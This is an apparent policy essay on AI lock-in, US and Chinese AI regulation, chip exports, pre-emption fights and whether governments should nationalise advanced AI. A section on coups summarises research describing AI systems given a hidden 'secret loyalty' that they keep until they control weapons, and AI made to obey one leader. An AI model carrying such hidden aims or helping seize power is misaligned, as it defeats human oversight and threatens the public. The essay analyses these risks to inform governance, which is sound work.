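Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about storing information and defending a dominant institution, and less confident about creating loyal AI systems and keeping their goals stable. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years unless it met aliens. But they argue mainly that lock-in is feasible and say much less about how likely it is.

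Finnveden and colleagues offer one reason to expect lock-in eventually. If the world has a fixed chance each year of entering a permanent state, it will almost certainly enter one at some point. At 0.1% a year, the chance is about 63% within a thousand years. But governments might learn to prevent lock-in, and the yearly chance could then fall quickly enough that it never happens. They reply that permanently preventing lock-in would itself require some lasting stability. That is true, but a rule that keeps the future open is very different from one that fixes a particular ideology.

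Holden Karnofsky, who thinks this could be the most important century in history, treats lock-in as a weak point in the case for that view. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on his blog Cold Takes, he calls his earlier discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues have since provided much more detail, but they say more about how a dominant institution could last than about how one would become dominant.

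The economist Robin Hanson, who has criticised the idea of lock-in, has often argued that large software systems and organisations "rot": they become harder to adapt as changes pile up, until people replace them with something simpler. Resetting AI systems to an earlier version would help prevent rot, but the old version would become more outdated as the world changed. The institution could avoid this by stopping the world from changing, but to do so safely, it would already need to control every serious competitor.

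Different institutions might also reach similar values if they all thought carefully for long enough. Governments' current choices would then matter less, except where an institution refused to think. Finnveden and colleagues accept that values could converge in this way. That possibility should not much reassure anyone worried about lock-in, because a ruler who wanted permanent power would have good reason to refuse.

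The most convincing part of the argument applies even without AGI, and over decades rather than a trillion years. Rulers have always depended on people who could refuse to obey. In August 1991 hardline Soviet officials tried to take power in Moscow, and the attempt collapsed after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, police and officials, a ruler would have less to fear from such refusals. That might keep a government in power for several extra decades, giving it time to make itself harder to remove.

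A government subsidy for one kind of chip will probably stop mattering when the chip becomes obsolete. A decision about whether AI systems can use force without human cooperation, and whose orders they must follow, could last longer because it could affect whether anyone can reverse later decisions.

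## Governments divided at home and competing abroad

Premise 6, that division at home and rivalry abroad do not cancel a state's influence, is only partly true. In 2026 American officials, companies and state legislatures repeatedly delayed or weakened one another's plans for AI, though some policy usually survived. Foreign rivalry limits the US government more than domestic division does. The government can keep a dangerous capability out of most people's hands for a while, but Chinese developers are only months behind and give many of their models away.

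### Agencies with different aims

Agencies within a government have different jobs, so they often want different things from the same technology. Officials who promote exports want American companies to sell more chips, while officials who plan for war worry about who buys them. If the president does not settle the disagreement, the government can end up following both policies.

Something similar happened with chip exports to China. According to licensing records that a House committee chair released, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, including 150,000 to Tencent and 75,000 to Alibaba (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since stopped sending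 its H200 to China.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had talked openly about disagreeing with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip limits. By 20 November he was playing this down and saying everyone was committed to Trump's instructions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

A president can reduce such conflicts by controlling agencies more closely, but outsiders may then trust the agencies less. One example is the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". In November 2026 two former officials said that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according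 to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

Critics fear that the White House could soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. One director lasted a few days in April, and the next resigned after a few months.

The evidence of interference is weak, because both former officials were anonymous and AP did not report that anyone had changed a finding. The centre had stopped publishing its safety reports by August, when members of Congress began asking why, apparently before the reporting arrangement began. But without published reports, outsiders cannot check whether political pressure has affected the results, which makes the arrangement more worrying.

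A draft House bill would have established the centre in law and provided $300 million over three years, ten times its present annual budget, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

### Companies that influence their regulators

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often get the regulation they want, a theory known as regulatory capture. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $100 million each and be worth $10 to each of 100 million people. The public would gain $1 billion, twice what the companies would lose. But each company has reason to spend millions fighting the rule, and hardly anyone would make an effort to protect $10.

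Stigler thought that industries sometimes want more regulation, since a rule can keep competitors out. One of his examples was the weight limits that American states put on lorries in the early 1930s. States tended to set tighter limits where railways carried goods over short distances and so competed most directly with lorries.

The best recent test of the theory for AI is the executive order that Trump was due to sign on 21 May 2026. The White House had invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the ceremony, but called it off about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*).

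Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and the investor David Sacks, who had been Trump's chief AI adviser until March, had all spoken to Trump since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Trump told reporters that he had postponed the executive order because he did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

The order was mild. Most of it concerned the government's own defences against hackers, and the section on reviewing new models stated that nothing in it authorised compulsory licensing. Sacks reportedly worried that voluntary review would become compulsory, which was reasonable given how the government treated GPT-5.6 a month later. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, accept that the testing centre might not have had enough staff. Developers had recently released six models in three months,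 and with a 90-day review all six could have been waiting at once.

Capture explains only part of what happened. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI favoured the voluntary system, so the industry had no single position. Trump already disliked regulation. The callers also had help inside the government. Semafor reported that they appealed to officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office who wanted AI to advance quickly, while a group that reportedly included Bessent wanted the order signed. Executives can block a policy more easily when officials already disagree about it.

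Stigler's theory could also explain why some companies supported the order. A large developer can withstand a long review more easily than a small one can, and officials would have helped choose which partners got early access. A theory that fits both support and opposition is hard to refute, so we need to look at what the lobbying achieved. Twelve days later Trump signed a version with a review of up to 30 days, so the callers had shortened the government's review but not prevented it.

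### Washington against the states

In the United States, federal law overrides, or pre-empts, conflicting state law. But a president usually can't pre-empt a state law without a statute from Congress. The Trump administration has wanted to pre-empt state AI laws since 2025, but as of early December 2026 Congress had not passed a statute doing so.

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump then tried to act without Congress through a December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list "onerous" state laws and directed it to deny some federal broadband money to states that had them. The list was overdue by May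 2026, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

The court cases have settled little about how far states can regulate AI either. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Justice Department backed xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on tools that turn pictures of people into fake nudes. In September a judge declined to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. xAI has appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

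The Justice Department and xAI also sued over Colorado's AI Act. The state replaced it with a weaker law in May, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). As in the Bell System case, the lawsuit may have changed behaviour before it ended. But Colorado's legislators had their own doubts about the original law and had already postponed it in 2025.

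In Congress, the main proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. The original version would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan proposed letting states keep stronger rules.

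If the federal law gave a company 15 days to report a dangerous incident and a state gave it three, the July version would override the state's rule. The rule would survive under Trahan's version because the federal law would set only a minimum.

The technology industry wants one national standard because different rules in each state are expensive to follow, especially for small companies. Its trade group, the CCIA, estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which depends on the group's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

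The dispute doesn't follow party lines. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, opposes broad pre-emption and calls three years, the length of one proposed freeze on state laws, "a lifetime in AI". He spoke at a debate on 1 December where two of the three speakers did not expect a comprehensive federal law within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

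They are probably right. From January, Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. That leaves them short of the 60 votes most bills need in the Senate, and far short of the two-thirds in both houses needed to override a veto by Trump.

The stalemate leaves the states with more influence. A company that sells one model nationwide may find it cheaper to follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere than to run a different safety programme in each state. Semafor reports that OpenAI has been seeking state laws with the White House's approval. But states cannot replace the federal government on national security, because they cannot control exports or call on the NSA.

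### China is divided too

China's leaders face no opposition party or independent courts, but they govern through agencies and local officials with their own interests. Political scientists call this fragmented authoritarianism.

Chinese agencies had different aims in regulating generative AI. In April 2023 the internet regulator, whose main concern is controlling what people can read, published a draft that would have made developers responsible for the accuracy of their training data and of all their models' output. Companies and academics objected that no developer could comply. Seven agencies, including the economic planning agency and the science ministry, issued the final rules in July. These rules required developers only to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and exempted systems that the public could not use.

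Local governments cause a different problem, which is overinvestment. A Chinese mayor's career depends partly on economic growth and on meeting the central government's targets, so when Beijing names a priority, many cities invest in it at once. *MIT Technology Review* reported in March 2025 that companies and local governments had announced more than 500 data-centre projects in the previous two years, and cited Chinese media reports that up to 80% of the new computing capacity was idle.

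That July, Xi Jinping asked officials whether every province really needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. A month later, the central government launched AI Plus, and its adoption targets gave every province another reason to do so.

Chinese companies and leaders do not always want the same things either. Beijing wants AI developers to use Chinese chips, but developers also want to keep up with American models. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged the developer DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. After repeated technical failures, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training.

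China's leaders can overrule a company more easily than an American president can. In November 2020 regulators halted what would have been the largest share sale in history, by the financial company Ant Group, two days before trading was due to start and after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in public. But the leaders have more trouble finding out what is happening in hundreds of cities, because local officials have good reason to report success.

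### How rivalry limits a government

A rule that binds only one country's companies can move an activity abroad instead of ending it. If an American rule prevents 100 risky projects and foreign companies take on 60 of them, the world has only 40 fewer. How many projects move depends on whether foreign companies have the chips and skills to take them on. For frontier AI, China has the skills but is short of the best chips.

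Models that anyone can download tighten the limit. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best of them were, on average, about three months behind the best closed models. Many of the strongest came from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

If the US government restricts a closed model because it is too good at hacking, there may be only a few months before anyone can download something similar. That is long enough to fix some important security flaws, but not to keep the capability scarce. The restriction might also lengthen this period by preventing other developers from training their models on the restricted model's answers.

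We can use the same estimate to examine Trump's fear that reviews would make the United States lose its lead. If a review delayed every American release by 30 days and Chinese developers carried on as before, a three-month lead in public models would shrink to two months. The lead would not shrink further, because each later release would also be 30 days late. A 90-day delay would have eliminated the lead. But American companies could keep training new models during a review, so their lead in research need not shrink.

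American companies are already using Chinese models. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service because it was good, fast and cheap. A safety rule for American developers does not cover a Chinese model that an American company has downloaded.

The US government can still regulate the companies that use such models, for example by keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work. Such rules would probably work on large companies, which have contracts and reputations to lose, but not on a criminal with a copy on a private computer.

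Open models limit China's government as well. It can make chatbots in China avoid certain political subjects, but anyone abroad can download an open model and retrain it to discuss them. If the government barred Chinese companies from publishing their best models, it would give up much of the influence those models have abroad.

### What governments have agreed

The United States and China have agreed in writing to talk about AI, but not to limit it. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, each government published its own account. Both accounts record an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) adds that the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

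The two accounts do not fully match. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House fact sheet, the leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese list doesn't mention this and calls the technology AI throughout.

Trump's and Xi's spoken remarks differed too. Before the summit, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi said at the White House that AI should always remain under human control, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

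The main result of their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, is known from spoken remarks. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reported that Trump announced "joint guardrails". In the much vaguer Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

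Bessent's wording is also vague about what the agreement covers. A drone that picks its own target makes a military decision, but a single strike may not count as a major action. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi made a narrower commitment to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that one in writing.

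Britain hopes for a broader agreement, and on 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

| Commitment | Form | Status in early December 2026 |
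|---|---|---|
| US-China AI dialogue | Written, in separate US and Chinese statements | Agreed in September; Trump and Xi discussed AI in November |
| US-China channel for AI incidents | Written, in separate US and Chinese statements | Agreed; no public sign that anyone has used it |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Spoken, by Bessent | Neither side has explained how it would work |
| "Joint guardrails" | Spoken, by Trump | No details |
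| Manchester Compact | Proposal by Britain | No other country has committed itself |

Even the written commitments may fail when they matter. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Either government could also refuse to use an incident channel, but setting one up would demand little of them and could prevent a serious misunderstanding. If a runaway AI agent attacked a Chinese bank from an American data centre, for example, both governments would want to establish quickly that it was an accident.

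The Manchester Compact faces a different obstacle because the G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding. Both the United States and China would have to accept the text, which gives each a reason to insist on vague wording. In February 2025 the United States and Britain refused to sign a fairly general declaration at an AI summit in Paris.

### What a middle power can influence

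A country without a frontier AI developer can still have influence if it controls something that developers need. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only one that sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China, and in 2023 it began to require export licences for some of the company's older machines.

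Chinese factories therefore have to make advanced chips with less suitable equipment, which raises costs and produces more faulty chips. In November 2026 Bessent said China was probably many years behind in chips. He had reason to present American policy as a success, but China is short of good chips, partly because of the Dutch restrictions.

It is less clear how much of this was a Dutch choice. The US government had been pressing the Dutch government to stop the sales since at least 2019. ASML's machines also contain American technology, so the US might have been able to block the exports itself. The Netherlands could probably have delayed the restrictions or demanded something in return, but a small country that relies on American protection would have found it hard to refuse for long.

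When the Dutch government uses this power, it also gives China a reason to end its dependence on Dutch machines. *Reuters* reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet machine, though it had not yet made a working chip. Until China has a machine that works well in a factory, the Dutch government can affect how many advanced chips China makes, but it has little influence over how American or Chinese developers use the chips they already have.

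## Whether governments will take over advanced AI, and whether they should

A US government takeover of advanced AI is unlikely in the next few years, though the chance is too large to ignore. In 2025 a group of forecasters and policy experts put the chance of a government-led project at about one in three. In 2026 officials gained more say over when companies release AI models, but the companies remained in charge of building them. A takeover would be harder to justify than strict regulation, because a regulator can deal with most of the dangers of private AI without giving one owner control of the technology.

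### A one-in-three chance

The most careful forecast comes from a three-hour online workshop that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, described in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025). Six of the eleven participants were professional forecasters, and five were experts on US AI policy with experience at places such as the Defense Department, the CIA and AI companies. Each made an estimate, read the others' estimates and reasons, looked at data on past inventions, joined a discussion and made a final estimate. The organisers averaged the results without asking the group to agree.

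The question was about a future AI system, which the organisers called AIR-10, that would make leading researchers ten times faster at improving AI algorithms. A team with this system could do as much in one week as a similar team could in ten weeks using no AI newer than 2022.

In a *government-led project*, the government both decides when AI training starts and stops and acquires the finished model. A project would not count if the president could halt a company's training run but the government never got the model, or if a company trained a model on its own and a law then made it hand over a copy.

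Participants assumed that somebody in the United States would build AIR-10 by the end of 2035. On average, they gave a 34% chance that a government-led project would build the first one, with forecasters averaging 28% and policy experts 40%. Participants also gave ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer of an ideal forecaster with all the available information, and these averaged 11% to 61%.

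| Route to a government-led project | What would happen | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium | The government coordinates two or more laboratories | 14% |
| Private contractor | One company agrees to build the system under contract | 9% |
| Government laboratory | A government laboratory does all the work | 4% |
| Nationalisation | A company starts the project and a government laboratory finishes it | 4% |
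| Legal compulsion | The government forces one company to build the system | 3% |

Participants expected the government to prefer the less coercive routes. Four thought it would not want to pick a winner among the companies, which favours a consortium. Four also pointed out that government laboratories were far behind in chips and talent. Nationalising a company could drive away the staff who made it valuable.

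The main reason to expect a government-led project was fear of China. The main reasons to doubt it were that officials would rather let companies lead and that AIR-10 might arrive before the government could organise a project. Three participants thought the government was more likely to acquire a system after a company had finished it. The 34% excludes that possibility, so it is not an estimate of the chance that the government ever takes control.

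Participants gave a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control a government-led project if there is one. Combined with the 34% chance that a government-led project produces the first AIR-10, this implies a chance of about 16% (0.34 × 0.46) that the first AIR-10 comes from a project under military or intelligence control. Military control is plausible because national security would be the most likely reason to start the project, and the Defense Department has a large budget. But the Energy Department has more supercomputers, and military control might exclude the many foreign researchers at leading AI companies.

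### What past inventions suggest

The organisers also showed participants data on 35 past US innovations, in five groups that each share a feature with AIR-10.

| Group | Share that were government-led |
|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | 40% |
| Ambitious technologies that scientists were openly trying to build | 63% |
| Technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
| Megaprojects costing more than 0.1% of US GDP | 78% |
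| Historically important AI models | 23% |

The simple average of the five shares is 52%. The organisers' statistical model gave 59%, with a 90% interval of 21% to 88%. It estimated how much each feature had raised or lowered the chance that the government led a project, then combined the five estimates for AIR-10. The model used flat priors, so its estimates of how much each feature matters came entirely from the 35 cases. It also treated all five groups as equally informative.

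The model did not include information about who leads AI today, how far behind government laboratories are or how soon AIR-10 might arrive. Participants had this information, which is probably why their estimates stayed well below 59%. Eight of the eleven raised their estimates because of the data, but mostly by small amounts. Differences between their first estimates explained about 90% of the differences between their final ones.

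The paper's caution about using megaprojects as a guide to AI was justified. Governments usually lead very expensive projects because few companies can pay for them, but Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together planned to invest about 2% of US GDP in 2026, roughly twenty times the threshold for a megaproject.

The 40% for general-purpose technologies is also weak evidence, because it comes from only five cases. The organisers took the list in *Economic Transformations* and left out technologies developed abroad or in several countries, including the steam engine, the railway, electricity and the car. That left the aeroplane, mass production, the computer, the internet and biotechnology, so 40% means two of them, most likely the computer and the internet. If we put back the nine excluded technologies from the Industrial Revolution onwards, and assume that no government led any of them,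 the share falls to 2 out of 14, or about 14%.

These technologies are still evidence that a general-purpose technology can develop without a government in charge, although several date from a time when governments were much smaller, and excluding foreign inventions makes sense in a forecast about the US government. The exclusions did not all shift the result in the same direction, since they also removed the Human Genome Project, which governments led, from the group of technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses.

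### Other forecasts and the events of 2026

The best-known prediction of a takeover is in *Situational Awareness* (2024), where former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that there would be "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. No such project existed by early December 2026, but the prediction allows until the end of 2028, and "some form" could include a partnership with private companies.

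Forecasts of government control over advanced AI vary widely. In 2025, Metaculus gave a 13% chance that a government project would develop the first "transformative" AI. That same year, traders on the play-money prediction market *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies* put the chance of this happening before 2030 at 30%. The price had jumped 15 points when Aschenbrenner's essay came out, although the essay was not evidence that officials had changed their plans. In June 2026, Octagon AI reported that traders on Kalshi, a real-money market, gave a 40% chance that the government would take control of some AI company or project before 2030. The forecasts differ partly because taking control of any AI project is much easier than building the first transformative system.

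The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) predicts that the US government will increase its control in stages. The government would first demand information about new models, then require its permission for some releases, and then bring companies into secret military and intelligence work. It would seriously consider an outright takeover only if those steps failed or a crisis occurred.

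Parts of all three stages had begun by the summer of 2026. Companies were letting the government test their models, and the NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's most capable model, Mythos, to look for weaknesses in Chinese computer networks. The government restricted Fable 5, a public version of Mythos, saying it had learned of a way to bypass the model's safeguards. Amazon's cloud business had reportedly warned about the problem. Anthropic replied that the problem was limited, and the dispute showed how unclear it was who had the authority to decide.

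The Cairo Review lists four events that could push the government further:

- A model becomes able to do something widely seen as dangerous, such as making biological weapons much easier to build.
- Officials find out about a major training run too late.
- The armed forces come to depend on frontier models.
- China makes a breakthrough, or something else threatens the American lead.

These events would make government control more likely, but not necessarily a government-led project as the workshop defined it. An official can block a release without deciding when training starts or stops. The year's events therefore give us more reason to expect the government to take over a finished model in an emergency than to lead its development from the start.

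A full takeover would also be very expensive. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion. That is more than four-fifths of annual federal discretionary spending. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman proposes that the government seize the companies and give their owners "$20 and bus fare" instead of a bailout. But the Constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes private property, so the courts would probably reject that price.

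China's government could take over a company more easily but has less reason to. According to The Cairo Review, it can already influence AI developers through registration rules, government purchases and access to computing power. If it seized a leading developer, the best researchers might leave and the company might fall behind.

### Oversight, contracting and ownership

People who argue about nationalisation often mean different things by it. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, counts export controls, subsidies and dependence on government contracts as early forms of nationalisation, and concludes that AI's nationalisation has already begun. By that standard, the government has partly nationalised most large industries. Separating kinds of control by who makes the decisions is more useful.

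| Kind of control | Who decides what to build | What the government can do if the company disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | The company, within legal limits | Block a release or impose a fine |
| Contracting | The company and the agency that pays it | Stop paying or find another supplier |
| Ownership | The government | Give an order or replace the managers |

The government can combine these approaches, for example by regulating every developer, buying models from two of them and running a small laboratory of its own. A small shareholding gives it little control by itself, so most of the arguments about ownership below concern a majority stake or a state laboratory.

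Cheng and Katzke argue in *Soft Nationalization* (2024) that a new Manhattan Project is an unrealistic model for AI. The wartime bomb project started with almost no private industry to take over, whereas AI had more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of workers by 2024.

### Slowing the race

Companies that race each other have a reason to neglect safety. Merging the leading Western developers would reduce that pressure, but Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues the gain might be small. Teams inside the merged project could still compete. Separate companies also have reasons to improve safety, because they can look for flaws in each other's systems and may win customers who want safer products.

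A regulator could slow all the companies without merging them, and some of their leaders now want this. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, describes proposals that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 30 November. The proposals include independent audits, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one, and government power to block training or releases. OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans.

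David Sacks objected that Amodei's plan was regulatory capture, because large companies can afford fixed costs that small ones cannot. A $20 million audit would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion a year, and all the revenue of one that earns $20 million. Congress could avoid most of this problem by applying the rules only to the most capable models. But that would exempt smaller models, which can also be dangerous, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

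The race with China is harder to slow. Suppose the United States would reach a dangerous level of AI in 18 months and China in 24. If the US government pooled all American chips and got there in 12 months, its lead would grow from six months to twelve, and it could spend the extra time on safety. But if China responded with its own central project and got there in 18 months, the lead would be six months again, and both countries would reach the dangerous level six months sooner.

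Forethought thinks centralising would probably intensify the race, although this depends on whether China has enough chips to speed up. A president who had justified the project as a way to beat China might also find it politically hard to pause, even with a longer lead.

### Guarding against theft

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of its training without paying for it. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend, and it could use the government's experience protecting nuclear weapons and secrets. Such protection can still fail, as it did when Klaus Fuchs passed designs from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union.

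Suppose five companies each have a 10% chance of having their model weights stolen in a given year, and that a thief needs only one set. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If the companies merged into a single project that attracted stronger attacks and had a 20% chance of theft, the merger would still cut the risk by about half. But if the government helped each company reduce its own risk to 3%, the total risk would fall to 14% without a merger.

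These figures are illustrative and assume that the thefts are independent. If all five companies used the same vulnerable software, one flaw could expose them all. But the example shows why the risk of theft supports security rules and government help more clearly than it supports government ownership. Forethought admits that it may be wrong about this if only a central project can be secure enough.

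### Who answers to the public

The best argument for public ownership is that people can vote out a government but not a chief executive. *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024) calls for the government to build its own data centres and models and hire its own AI experts. It points out that Elon Musk acknowledged withholding Starlink satellite service to thwart a Ukrainian attack. If the government depended on a few AI companies, their owners could interfere with its policy in the same way.

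Sitaraman and Pascal also doubt that contracts are a good substitute. Defence contractors often deliver late and over budget, and the government keeps hiring them because it has few alternatives. A public laboratory could do some of the work and would help officials judge what companies were selling. The public system they propose would exist alongside private AI companies, which would be subject to rules like those for railways and telephone networks. These rules would, for instance, stop a cloud provider from favouring its own AI models.

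In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders propose that, if the companies fail, the government should turn their research teams into national laboratories and run their data centres like public water or electricity utilities. The laboratories could work on useful public services instead of trying to replace human workers. A crash would also make the companies much cheaper to buy. But Schneier and Sanders would cut salaries to civil-service levels, and many of the best researchers might leave for any private companies that survived.

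Public ownership doesn't guarantee public accountability. Sitaraman and Pascal acknowledge that the US government has spied on civil rights leaders and collected data on ordinary people in bulk, and they call for strict privacy rules and independent oversight. The government would probably classify much of a project meant to keep powerful AI from China. The more it classified, the weaker the accountability argument for public ownership would be, because voters, journalists and most members of Congress cannot supervise work they are not allowed to see.

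### The danger of a coup

The most serious argument against a single state project is that it could make a coup easier. In Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), *AI-Enabled Coups*, the danger comes from AI systems that are better than top human experts at tasks such as planning, hacking and designing weapons. There are three ways in which such systems could help a small group take power:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them.
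- Someone could give AI systems a *secret loyalty*, a hidden aim of serving one person, which they could keep until they controlled weapons.
- A few people could keep the most powerful AI for themselves and use it to outwit everyone else.

Leaving AI to a few companies is also dangerous, because their executives could do this too, not only presidents and generals. An executive who had replaced most of the company's researchers with AI could order those systems to build a secret loyalty into the next model, and the government might then buy that model for its armed forces.

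A single project would make all this harder to detect, because no one outside it would have the expertise to check its systems. It would also combine the best AI with the government's existing power over soldiers and police. If several companies were developing AI, a president who wanted to misuse it would need their help or have to coerce them, and a rival company might expose the plan. Davidson and colleagues advise governments to avoid centralising AI unless this is necessary to reduce other risks.

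The best reply is that competition may not last. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of a 40% chance that, once AI takes over AI research, better software alone would produce three years of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months. A company four months ahead could then become far more powerful than its rivals, and the government might be the only institution able to restrain it.

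Forethought suggests ways to prevent this without a takeover. A law could require the leading company to accept outside supervision and sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It could also make the company sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing used for its best. These measures would reduce the company's lead, but they would also put weights in more places where someone could steal them.

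### Competition and foreign customers

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, opposes both full and partial government ownership of AI. He argues in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that competing companies discover which ideas work, while officials would have to choose in advance if the government owned AI. Schneier and Sanders reply that the leading models are already very similar and that separate training runs waste money and energy.

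Competing companies may be more likely than a single project to make a breakthrough, but they may also duplicate each other's work. If five companies each spend $10 billion on a different approach, and each has an independent 20% chance of a breakthrough, the chance of at least one breakthrough is 67%. A single project trying one approach would cost $40 billion less but have only a 20% chance. If all five companies tried the same approach, the extra $40 billion would buy very little. A government project could also pay for several approaches, as the Manhattan Project did, but the same managers would choose them all.

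Thierer prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone, which could spread the wealth from AI and make companies pay for harm. They would do less to stop a foreign government from stealing a model. Preventing that might take specific security requirements for companies and help from intelligence agencies.

Another reason for caution is that government control could drive away foreign customers. The Cairo Review warns that when Washington gains power over AI releases, open models become more attractive, particularly Chinese ones, because Washington cannot withdraw them. The restriction on Fable 5 showed that this risk comes with oversight as well as ownership. A regulator that published its rules and gave notice would probably drive away fewer customers than one that issued sudden orders.

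Several governments could also share control. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines whether they should develop artificial general intelligence together. Joint development might make other countries less afraid of American domination, but would require much closer cooperation than the US and China have managed so far.

### Political misuse

A government that owned an AI developer could tell it what its models may say, or use them against its opponents. Private ownership can prevent some misuse. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic could refuse to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans, while the managers of a state laboratory could have lost their jobs for refusing. The Pentagon could still buy from others, so Anthropic's refusal limited what it would sell without deciding national policy, though some people would see it as a company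 overruling an elected government on a question of defence.

Ownership also creates conflicts of interest. If the government held 5% of a company worth $1 trillion, a safety rule that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost taxpayers $5 billion. Kalash therefore proposes that an independent public fund hold any shares, with few or no votes, and that the company get no special treatment from regulators. This would give taxpayers some of the profits but the government very little control.

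Regulators can misuse their power too. When officials approved early access to GPT-5.6 one customer at a time, they could have favoured the president's friends without owning any shares in the model's developer. Clear legal standards, written reasons for each decision and quick appeals to a court would make such favouritism harder. Agencies can also misuse contracts by cancelling them to punish a company.

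### When a takeover might be justified

Control by a few companies is probably better than state ownership if oversight is strong, because the companies can check each other and the government can restrain them all. If nobody regulates the companies, it is a poor alternative. Strong oversight requires a competent regulator, which the United States does not yet have. But a government that could not regulate AI companies well would probably struggle to run one too.

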